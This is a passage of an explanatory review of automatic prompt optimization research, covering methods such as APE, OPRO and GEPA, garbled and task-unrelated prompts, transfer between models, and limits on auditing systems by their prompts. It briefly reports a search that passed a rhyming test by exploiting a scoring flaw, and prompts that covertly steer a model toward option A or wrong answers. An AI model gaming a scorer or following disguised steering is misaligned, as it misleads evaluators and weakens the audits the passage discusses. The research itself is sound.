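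Even so, the ability to judge reviews probably came from the model. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 94 bits of information, and ten label words carry about 156 more. The total is equivalent to about 30 characters of plain text, which is far too little to hold a general method for judging film reviews.

### Having a language model write the candidates

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private. The candidate prompts may also be unreadable. From 2022, researchers increasingly had a language model write the candidates instead.

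APE gives a model five inputs with their outputs and prompts it to guess the instruction that produced them. It collects about 50 guesses, scores them on a few questions, drops the low-scoring guesses and scores the rest on more questions. It can also prompt the model for variations on the best instructions, but this helped only slightly. On 24 simple language tasks, APE's instructions did at least as well as ones written by people. The interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones.

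Zhou and colleagues then looked for a better phrase than "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues had found by hand. They used that phrase to get solutions from the instruction-tuned GPT-3, discarded the wrong ones, and searched for the opening that made the correct solutions most probable. The best one they found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and then mentioned getting the right answer. It raised accuracy over the earlier phrase by 3.3 points on MultiArith, to 82.0%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K, to 43.0%. These gains are small. The gain on GSM8K amounts to about 30 of its 1,319 test problems, and the new phrase improved results on only six of the twelve tasks they tried.

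*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that gives the writing model a record of the search so far. In each round, the model sees the 20 best instructions yet found, in ascending order of score, and three sample questions. It writes eight new instructions, a second model tries them out, and the results go into the record for the next round. For GSM8K, the search used 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260.

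The best instruction appeared in round 107: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The table shows GSM8K scores for the two models, with each phrase placed at the beginning of the answer:

| Phrase | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 34.0% |
| Kojima and colleagues' phrase | 40.7% | 71.8% |
| APE's phrase | 43.0% | 58.8% |
| OPRO's phrase | not tested | 80.2% |

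OPRO's phrase beat the human phrase by 8.4 points on PaLM 2-L, the Google model used in the search. APE's phrase had narrowly beaten the human phrase on the model it was meant for, but scored 13 points below it on PaLM 2-L.

The record of scores seems to help. When Yang and colleagues asked a model for 50 instructions at once without showing it the record, none beat the starting phrase, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8%. With the record, OPRO reached 76.3% within its first few rounds using "Let's do the math!".

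People would have trouble predicting these scores from the meaning of the prompts. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. An instruction that combines it with the step-by-step phrase, asking to work together to solve the problem step by step, scored 49.4%, lower than either phrase alone.

### GEPA's loop

OPRO's record contains scores but doesn't explain them. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had the writing model read what happened in each trial before it revised a prompt. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, can also improve systems that make several calls to a model, each with its own prompt. It has a limited number of trials, each of which runs the system on one task and scores the result.

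GEPA divides the sample into tasks to learn from and tasks for comparing prompts. It scores the starting prompt on all the comparison tasks, and then repeats the following loop:

1. Choose an earlier version of the system to revise, and one of its prompts.
2. Run that version on a small batch of the learning tasks. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its output, together with any comments from the scorer, such as the error messages from a program that would not compile.
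3. Give all this to a language model along with the current prompt. The model works out what went wrong or right and writes the lesson into a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same batch. If it does not score higher than the old one, discard it.
5. If it does, add it to the pool and score it on all the comparison tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the comparison tasks.

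The choice in step 1 works differently from most searches. Suppose that three prompts have these scores on four comparison tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one task, unless another prompt is at least as good on every task and better on one. It drops C because A solves every task C solves, plus task 3. It keeps B because only B solves task 4. GEPA then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. A search that always revises the best prompt overall would pick A every time. With an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, GEPA's rule raised scores on four benchmarks by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

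Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO had 24,000 trial runs for each benchmark.

| Benchmark, with Qwen3 8B | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
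| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is 6 points, and nearly all of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which require searching for documents. GRPO did better on AIME. The best-known figure, that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer trial runs, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, but that prompt was only 1.7 points better than the starting one. Over the six benchmarks, GEPA used 3,936 runs on average, about a sixth as many as GRPO. Researchers often give reinforcement learning hundreds of thousands of runs, so the comparison shows that prompt search does well when runs are limited, but not which method would do better with many more.

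The HotpotQA system searches once with the original question, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second query. The starting prompt told the model only to produce a `query` from a `question` and a `summary_1`. The prompt GEPA found for GPT-4.1 Mini explains that the query is for a second search and should look for whatever the first one missed. It includes the advice "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1". A person who knew the system could have written much of this, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model what its job is.

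### What a higher score can mean

When a short phrase produces a large gain, the ability must have been in the model already. OPRO's phrase contains no arithmetic and no facts about the problems, yet it raised PaLM 2-L's score on GSM8K from 34.0% to 80.2% without changing the weights. It also beat the human-written phrase by 9.6 points on MultiArith and 9.4 on AQuA, two other sets of math problems, so its benefit was not limited to GSM8K. Shin and colleagues described the score from a prompt as a lower bound on what a model knows. A better prompt can raise this bound, and a failed search does not show that the ability is missing.

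This argument gets weaker as prompts get longer. In one experiment, GEPA optimized prompts for GPT-4o, which was writing programs for a specialised AMD processor. When a program failed to compile, the search could look up the relevant part of the technical manuals and pass it to the model that revised the prompt. GPT-4o's programs originally used 4.25% of the processor's vector capacity on average, compared with 26.85% with a single optimized prompt. The prompt may well have supplied knowledge that the model lacked. That makes the result weaker evidence of a hidden ability but stronger evidence for the program view, since a program is supposed to supply what the machine lacks.

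Optimized prompts can also contain facts about the test. *ReflectivePrompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues, 2025) started one search with a single sentence about putting objects in order. The optimized prompt specifies three objects, describes the kinds of clues, and adds an example with a list of possible answers. The list has only four of the six possible orders, and the clues in the example do not determine which is right. Zhuravlev and colleagues also remark that large models can score decently even with prompts unrelated to the task.

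Sometimes an optimized prompt scores higher because it changes the format of the model's answers. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six search methods on chess puzzles. The prompts listed every legal move, but before optimization, 9% of one model's moves were counted as illegal. Some of these were probably legal moves written in the wrong format, so a prompt that fixed the format would have raised the score without improving the model's chess.

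A search can also exploit a flaw in the scoring. One of APE's tasks was to write a word that rhymes with the input. A plain instruction to do so scored 55%. APE instead selected an instruction to write a function that capitalises the first letter of a string, and this scored 100%. The model returned the input word with a capital letter, and the scoring counted a word as rhyming with itself. When the researchers added examples of real rhymes to this prompt, accuracy fell to 3%.

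Finally, the prompt that scores highest in a search may owe its score partly to luck. Suppose that 20 prompts would each get 65% right in the long run, and a search compares them on 150 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 7 points too high on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because the search tests all the prompts on the same questions. Yang and colleagues found that training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores, although most of their prompts still scored higher than the human-written ones on the test.

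### Whether the search learns from its reasons

GEPA and similar methods produce plausible explanations of why a prompt failed, and the next prompt is often better, but this does not show that the explanation caused the improvement. The term "textual gradient", used for the written criticism in some of these methods, suggests that it did, by analogy with the gradient AutoPrompt uses to choose which tokens to try.

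Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy by giving the critic false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts for graduate-level science questions, puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs they replaced the right answers with wrong ones, so the critic explained how to reach wrong answers. If the search learned from these explanations, the prompts should have become worse.

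Melcer and colleagues found no significant drop on any of the three tasks. In the main comparisons, with 30 runs of each kind, the experiment had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. They think the search mostly picks up general advice, such as to reason before answering, avoid answering "unknown", or stay within the length limit, and rarely picks up anything from a particular question. The result resembles earlier ones in which few-shot prompts worked almost as well with random labels as with correct ones.

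The searches did use the model's output, however. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it results helped on two of the three tasks, but feedback helped more on the puzzles and the arithmetic. A search given the model's answers but no answer key also did worse on the puzzles.

*STEVE* (September 2026) reports that one round of feedback on cases the model had got wrong raised accuracy considerably, while feedback on cases it had got right lowered it sharply. Repeated rounds on hard cases alone eventually made the prompt worse. The gain from feedback on failures may help explain the result with false answers, since a wrong answer key makes nearly every case look like a failure and so leads the critic to suggest changes.

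Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of choosing what to show the model that rewrites prompts in a search based on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. Showing the model only failures gave the largest average gain on new questions, 8.0 points. A random mix of failures and successes gave 3.6 points. When the model saw no examples but the search tested its prompts on a few questions before keeping them, the gain was 4.5 points.

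Rewriting prompts in response to failures had the higher average gain only because of one benchmark, LiveBench-Math, where it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four benchmarks, it gained an average of 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for rewriting prompts without seeing the failures and testing the results. Answers that exceeded the length limit counted as failures, so shorter answers may explain some of the gain on LiveBench-Math. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per benchmark, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

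Their results give only limited support to the idea that a search depends on analyzing mistakes. Much of the gain comes from writing plausible variations and testing them fairly. Examples did matter on HotpotQA, where blind rewriting never improved on the starting prompt. Alternating between blind rewriting and rewriting from examples gained 7.8 points there, and telling the model to write down useful facts from the examples gained 6.0. But four other methods that used examples, including the one given only failures, also ended with the starting prompt.

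The measured scores can also be misleading. On a set of graduate-level science questions, eight of the nine methods changed the prompt. All eight new prompts scored 4 to 7 points higher than the original on the questions used to choose them, but lower than the original on new questions.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A Python program should give the same result on any computer with a Python interpreter. Similarly, an optimized prompt that works because it states a good procedure should also help other models that can follow instructions. But if the prompt works because it corrects one model's tendencies, it may not help another model and may even worsen its results.

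In early work, Zhou and colleagues found that instructions chosen for the instruction-tuned GPT-3 worked badly on the original GPT-3, and vice versa. The original model did best with prompts it had written itself, even when they made little sense to people.

Later prompts have transferred better, though not reliably. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts it developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Qwen3 8B prompts also beat those that three competing methods had developed on GPT-4.1 Mini. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts developed on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases did worse than the original prompts.

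Studies from 2026 found mixed results when prompts found for one model were used on another. In Lesort and colleagues' chess experiments, 31 of 49 transfers helped the new model, 16 hurt it and 2 made no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test of each of 11 models' prompts on all the others, using one benchmark of 400 questions. The transferred prompts mostly had no effect or did harm, with an average change of −1.4%, and the models' answers to about 90% of the questions stayed the same.

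Prompts transferred better between models in other tests. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) describes a search for sets of prompts that make a model's creative writing more varied. Prompts found using two other models gave a small Qwen model about two thirds of the gain in variety that it got from its own. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) describes a similar test on models that answer questions about images. Prompts that its new method developed on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on the target model than a prompt that a competing method developed directly on the target, but lower than the prompt that the new method developed there.

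The prompt's content may explain some of these differences. GEPA's advice about the second search describes the document-retrieval system, which stays the same when someone replaces the model. A reminder to keep answers short helps only a model that tends to run out of space. The tests do not cleanly separate these kinds of content, but *APO-DD* (2026) offers suggestive evidence from the task of working out which messages in a group chat belong to the same conversation. Researchers developed two kinds of optimized prompt on a Qwen model, where both helped, and then tried them on Google's Gemma. There, the kind with detailed rules and a decision procedure for the task did as well as the starting prompt or better in every setting, while the other kind usually did worse than the starting prompt.

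## Prompts whose wording does not explain their effect

Some of the prompts that score best in an automatic search make no sense to people. For example, Shin and colleagues' prompt for judging film reviews was a string of apparently unrelated words. Other prompts are readable but seem to have nothing to do with the task. Someone reading either kind of prompt would have little chance of predicting what the model would do.

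### Garbled text with the same effect

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts that do almost the same thing as ordinary ones. They first needed a way to measure how similar two prompts are in their effects. For a given model, a prompt assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so they compared the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p* is the original prompt, p is the other prompt and d is a continuation, the divergence is

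d_KL(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where E is the average over continuations that the model writes after p*. The divergence is zero only if every continuation is equally likely after both prompts. On this definition, two prompts with zero divergence are equivalent for that model, however different they look.

The researchers could not average over all possible continuations, so they sampled 100 for each original prompt. Then they searched for the prompt p that made those continuations most probable. Their method, like AutoPrompt, uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. They ran it on Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same continuations and asked it to guess the prompt.

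| Source | Prompt | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
| Search | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical continuation is about 80 times as probable after the original prompt as after the garbled one. Spread over a continuation of 100 tokens, that difference comes to between 4% and 5% a token, compared with about 18% for GPT-4's guess. The garbled prompt's effect is therefore close to the original's but not identical.

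The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess. For 92 of 100 prompts, its result was then closer to the original than that guess was. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it did only about as well as GPT-4. Penalising unnatural text made the results more readable but less accurate.

Another example shows why a garbled prompt can beat a sensible paraphrase. For the original prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", while the search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The garbled prompt contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and *két* is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess leaves out both "two" and "ways", so the search seems to have recovered part of the instruction's meaning and written it in a mixture of languages.

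The recognisable words may also explain why the garbled prompts work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts made for Vicuna to a range of models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 prompts, Vicuna itself for 71, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Gemini Pro's higher score suggests that the prompts don't work mainly by exploiting some peculiarity of Vicuna. The rating is also a much looser measure than the divergence, since a response can answer the original prompt without resembling what that prompt would have produced.

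In another experiment, the researchers used Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same data, and started every search from arbitrary tokens. The prompts they found transferred well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger.

### What the strings contain

In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues studied what each token in a garbled prompt does. They had a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that led to exactly the same continuation. One passage ended with a critic's name, "wrote" and an opening quotation mark, and the model continued it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The garbled prompt that produced the same continuation includes the word "critics" and also ends with a quotation mark.

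The last token mattered far more than the others. The researchers could hardly ever delete or replace it without changing the continuation. It also usually led naturally into the next word. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the garbled prompts never occur in the model's training text, but the pair made of the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing.

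Some of the other tokens do nothing. The researchers could shorten 73% of the garbled prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, without changing the continuation. The search had to fill ten places, so it probably left useless tokens in the ones that weren't needed.

To find out what the remaining tokens do, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each one with 10,000 common tokens in turn. For half the tokens, at most 15 substitutes left the continuation unchanged, and these tended to be related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". They called these tokens keywords. Other tokens, which they called fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, but deleting them did change the continuation. Melamed and colleagues had replaced tokens with a single "unknown" marker and found that this disrupted garbled prompts more than ordinary ones, which they took as a sign that even the strange tokens matter.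 Rakotonirina and colleagues' results suggest that many of the strange tokens matter only because some token has to fill that position.

The effect of a garbled prompt depends on the order of its tokens as well as its keywords. When the researchers shuffled every token except the last, the continuation usually changed completely. Changing a keyword could also have a fairly sensible effect. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But this was only a tendency. When a replacement changed a single word of the continuation, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance.

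People can recognise some of this structure. The four researchers labelled each token as important or unimportant, and the tokens they called important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they were experts and could see the continuation while they worked, and all four agreed on only 63% of a sample of 50 tokens. They also did not try to predict what a garbled prompt would do, which is much harder than explaining the prompt once you know its effect.

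Ordinary text behaved similarly. The researchers could shorten nearly all of the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and removed 61% of their tokens on average. The last token was again the most important. A Pythia model's continuation evidently depends little on much of what a human reader would consider part of the text's meaning. However, the continuations were only about eight tokens long, which left little room for the deleted words to make a difference.

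In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found the same kind of imbalance in 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens to make its garbled prompts easier to read. For a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, the search produced a list of words that begins with "Bee Squeak Dickie" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence, about six times as much as removing any other token. The full stop also had the greatest influence in the original sentence. In the two models whose training text the researchers could examine, garbled prompts used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that models are trained less on rare tokens, so these may stand out more during the search.

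They then looked at the network's activations. Using only a few of these values, a simple classifier could tell garbled prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, but it performed close to chance when separating two sets of ordinary prompts. In the instruction-tuned models, a garbled prompt and its original started out with similar representations, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few, so the network reached nearly the same output through different intermediate representations. However, switching off the values that best separated the two kinds of prompt disrupted both about equally in most layers, so garbled prompts don't seem to depend on a separate mechanism.

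### Whether garbled text carries meaning

A garbled prompt that reproduces one continuation might work like a password, with no meaning that the model could use for anything else. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this by asking questions about garbled text. To make the text, they shuffled the words of an ordinary sentence, inserted some exclamation marks, and then searched for token swaps that made two small models as likely as possible to recover the original sentence when asked to translate the string into English.

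The researchers garbled short statements about invented companies, people and so on, then asked several models questions about them in plain English. The models could not have known the answers from training. They also did this with 100 easy word problems from GSM8K. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that had played no part in the search, among them GPT-4o:

| Text the questions refer to | Invented facts | Word problems |
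|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Result of the search | 80% | 54% |

The models, including those from other companies, got usable information from the garbled text. Duan and colleagues concluded that the models pick out the relevant words, ignore the noise and work out how those words fit together. When the researchers decoded a model's internal representations, they found the keywords in an order closer to the original.

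The password idea cannot explain these results, but the results also don't show that models have their own secret language. In one of the word problems, Carly collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14. The garbled version contains all four numbers as well as "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", so a patient person might also solve it. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that words from the original remain in the strings, and that the results were much worse when they excluded these words from the search.

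They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers after garbling the instructions. The resulting chat models did about as well as ones trained on the original instructions, and in most comparisons better than ones trained on random instructions. This is further evidence that the strings contain information, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it is weaker evidence of what a prompt can do to a fixed model.

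### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

A prompt can also be clear English and still be a poor guide to what the model does. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on a task called natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." They wrote more than 30 templates, each of which puts some text around the two sentences:

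| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark that boiling bonito flakes too long makes the stock too strong |
| Empty | None |

The remark about bonito flakes worked as well as a correct instruction in every model tested, including GPT-3. Some misleading templates also worked about as well, but which ones did varied by model. Empty templates did much worse. The words used for the two answers, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the meaning of the instruction.

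But in most of these experiments the models also had labelled examples. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned all the models except GPT-3 on up to 256 examples, and put GPT-3's examples in the prompt. A model given 16 pairs of sentences with the right answers can work out the task without the instruction. Similarly, the few-shot prompts with random labels worked because the models already knew the tasks. Without examples, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance with any instruction. Only versions of T0, a model with extensive instruction tuning, could do the task without examples. T0++, the version with the most instruction tuning, did significantly better with correct instructions than with any other kind.

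Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Two years later, they and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They recruited people online and gave each person one pair of sentences with one of the templates and a choice of "Yes" or "No". People who saw irrelevant text ignored it and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and they did this more consistently than the models. With a remark about English inflections between the sentences, people gave the expected answer 79% of the time and GPT-4 75%.

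Misleading instructions are therefore the better test. The researchers paired them with sentences for which the instruction and the inference task have opposite answers. One item states that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, asks whether the next sentence has lots of similar words, and continues "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer to the instruction is yes, but a reader judging whether the second sentence follows from the first would answer no. People mostly followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, usually judged inference whatever the question was, and GPT-3.5 did so less often.

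GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though not reliably. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, everyone in the human group answered that question, but GPT-4 always judged whether the first sentence implied the second. A model that answers the wrong question fails the basic test of whether changing the text changes the computation to match. Most models failed this test in 2021, but by mid-2023 the best one usually passed. Webson and colleagues could not tell whether larger scale, better data or a different kind of training caused the improvement, because OpenAI had published so little about GPT-4.

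### Unrelated prompts that raise scores

Webson and Pavlick wrote their irrelevant templates by hand and did not select the best ones. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for unrelated prompts that score well. The language model Qwen3.5-27B first writes 24 system prompts that are supposed to have nothing to do with the task but still get the model to answer the user's question. It is given suggested themes, such as sealed chambers, silent rites and classified files. The search tests the prompts on sample questions, keeps the best five and has Qwen3.5-27B write 24 variations on them. After three rounds of variations, it picks the prompt that scores best on a separate set of questions.

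A word filter removes prompts that refer to the task. For mathematics, the forbidden words include "number", "calculate", "equation" and "proof". Medical prompts may not mention patients or diagnosis. The instructions to the writing model also forbid words such as "correct", "precise" and "verify", so that it doesn't just tell the other model to do well.

The winning GSM8K prompt for Qwen3.5-27B gives the model the role of an archivist who burns each inquiry until "only one symbol survives the flames". It specifies a gritty tone, very few words, and a last line that begins with "Final answer:" and gives the surviving shape.

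The researchers compared their prompts with seven handwritten methods, such as asking the model to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, a search method that writes prompts about the task. These are the scores on Qwen3.5-27B:

| Benchmark | Step by step | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.1% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 33.0% | 33.3% | 46.0% |
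| MedQA (medical exams) | 73.5% | 82.3% | 88.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3% | 49.6% | 54.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 95.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 58.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 41.9% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| Average | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

A single unrelated prompt used for all seven benchmarks did just as well, averaging 73.3%. The results were weaker on the three smaller models. The unrelated prompts scored about the same as PromptWizard on OLMo-3-7B and about a point below the step-by-step instruction on the smallest Qwen model. On Llama-3.2-1B, they beat PromptWizard by 3.6 points but did no better than the best handwritten method.

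Batorski and colleagues concluded that prompts unrelated to the task can systematically steer a model. They also compared the network's representations of each prompt and of a description of the task. By this measure, the prompts they found were hardly more similar to the task than random text about restoring a lighthouse lens.

### Less mysterious explanations

Part of the unrelated prompts' advantage may come from a weak baseline. Qwen, which develops the model, reports that Qwen3.5-27B scores 86.1% on MMLU-Pro and 85.5% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. With the step-by-step instruction, Batorski and colleagues got 41.9% on MMLU-Pro and 33.3% on GPQA, where guessing on the four-option questions would give 25%. The scores are not directly comparable because, according to the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, Qwen used the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning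 before it answers. Even so, the baseline that the unrelated prompts beat was far below the model's best performance.

The most likely reason for the low scores is that Batorski and colleagues stopped every response after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A model that reasons step by step about a hard science question can easily need more than that, and a response cut off before it gives an answer counts as wrong. The archivist prompt asks for minimal words, and the prompt that worked for all seven benchmarks goes further and tells the model to give only the result, with no context or justification. Such prompts could raise scores just by getting the model to answer before the cutoff.

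The results in the table fit this explanation. The unrelated prompts scored 25 points higher than the step-by-step instruction on MMLU-Pro and 21 points higher on GPQA, where a full explanation would be long, and did no better on OpenBookQA, where there is little to explain. But length may not explain the whole gain, because the winning prompt for MATH500 seems likely to encourage a long response. It describes a scribe copying a forbidden text and includes an instruction to give details such as the scratch of the quill. Batorski and colleagues did not discuss responses that were cut off, and rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

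The researchers also tried replacing most of the English in the prompts with random characters. On GPQA these prompts scored 55.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, slightly more than the readable ones. But they still contained a few plain instructions. One published example includes instructions to pick the mark, stop, write one character and add no extra text. If these phrases are enough without the story, the request for a short answer in the right format explains the prompts' effect better than the story does.

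The word filter also cannot detect metaphors. The winning GPQA prompt for Qwen3.5-27B describes a sorter with four coloured tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot. It contains no science, but it describes a multiple-choice question well. Similarly, the GSM8K prompts avoid mathematical language but still call for a single final answer. Comparing representations doesn't solve this problem, because a story about tiles can be far from a description of graduate-level science and still explain what to do with four options.

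When the researchers moved prompts between benchmarks, OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on GSM8K with the prompt found for MedQA, compared with 89.7% with the prompt found for GSM8K. The answer format probably explains the difference. The MedQA prompt likely asks for a letter, as the published prompts for other multiple-choice benchmarks do, and a letter is always wrong on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers.

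Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make a model behave in a particular way without telling it to. For example, their prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A for more than 99% of GPQA questions, compared with 92% for a direct command to pick the first answer. In one published prompt for this goal, only the first breath in a cave forms a visible cloud, and when the model receives a series of options, the first is the only one it can feel. A prompt for wrong answers tells the model to select the option that seems like a mistake. These are thinly disguised instructions, and the researchers had asked the writing model for suitable themes. Most people who read the prompts carefully could guess their purpose.

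Direct commands worked much better on this model when the goal was harder to express as a metaphor. When told to give a prime number, it did so 66% of the time, compared with 15% for a prompt about an indivisible object. For numbers below 10, the figures were 78% and 18%. Some of the apparent successes are also close to chance. With one of these prompts, the smallest Qwen model got 81% of GPQA questions wrong, but guessing would get about 75% wrong.

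### How much comes from the scoring

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score. Batorski and colleagues cite studies from 2021 onwards that found effects from the prompt's format, the choice and order of examples, and the order of answer options. According to their summary, Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that the way researchers score answers can make models look more sensitive to prompt changes than they are.

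One of these methods is rigid matching, in which a program compares the model's response with the expected text. If the program looks for "B" and the model writes the full text of option B, the answer counts as wrong. A prompt change that leads the model to write letters instead of sentences then raises the score, even if the model chooses the same options as before. In a similar earlier case, Nye and colleagues' model computed the right values for Python programs but reported them under the wrong variable name.

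The other method compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", without having the model write anything, and counts the more probable one as the model's choice. A remark about bonito flakes could change which of two nearly equal probabilities is higher without affecting what the model would have written if it had been free to explain itself. Webson and Pavlick used this method, which may be one reason the choice of answer words mattered so much in their study.

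Scoring cannot fully explain prompt sensitivity. For their comparison with people, Webson and colleagues designed the misleading questions so that following the instruction and ignoring it would lead to opposite answers. A model that ignored the instruction was doing a different task. But a difference of a few points between two prompts means little until someone has read the responses and checked that the model's choices changed, and not only their format.

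### Unreadable programs

Unreadable prompts don't refute the view that a prompt is a program. Ordinary computers run programs in machine code, which consists of long strings of numbers that hardly anyone can read. The 23-symbol language that Qiu and colleagues designed for their transformer is also baffling to most people, yet its prompts specify every step of a computation.

A processor's manufacturer publishes a manual that defines what each instruction does, and software can translate machine code back into something a programmer can follow, but no such manual exists for "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Rakotonirina and colleagues could sort tokens into keywords and fillers only by trying thousands of replacements on one model. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" had a sensible effect, as changing part of a program should, but similar replacements often did not.

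These experiments also don't involve much of a procedure. The models could already describe how stars form and answer exam questions, so even the best garbled or unrelated prompts only brought out existing abilities. The experiments are evidence that a prompt can select an ability without describing it in a way people understand, but they provide very little evidence about whether an unreadable prompt could teach a model a new sequence of steps.

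The evidence refutes the belief that reading a prompt tells you what the model will do. Garbled prompts are the less troubling case, since nobody who reads one thinks they have understood it. The archivist prompt is easy to read, but most readers would expect it to make answers to maths problems worse. If the limit on length explains its success, a reader could have predicted the effect only by noticing the request for few words and knowing that the software running the model was set to cut off long answers, which the prompt did not mention.

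### Auditing a system by its prompts

Companies, regulators and researchers sometimes examine an AI system by reading its developer's system prompt. This is useful because an instruction to hide a product's defects or favour one supplier is evidence of what the developer wanted, whether or not the model obeys it. Current models also follow plain instructions much better than the models of 2021 did. But a harmless-looking prompt, even one that tells the model to treat all customers equally, is weak evidence that the system behaves as the prompt suggests.

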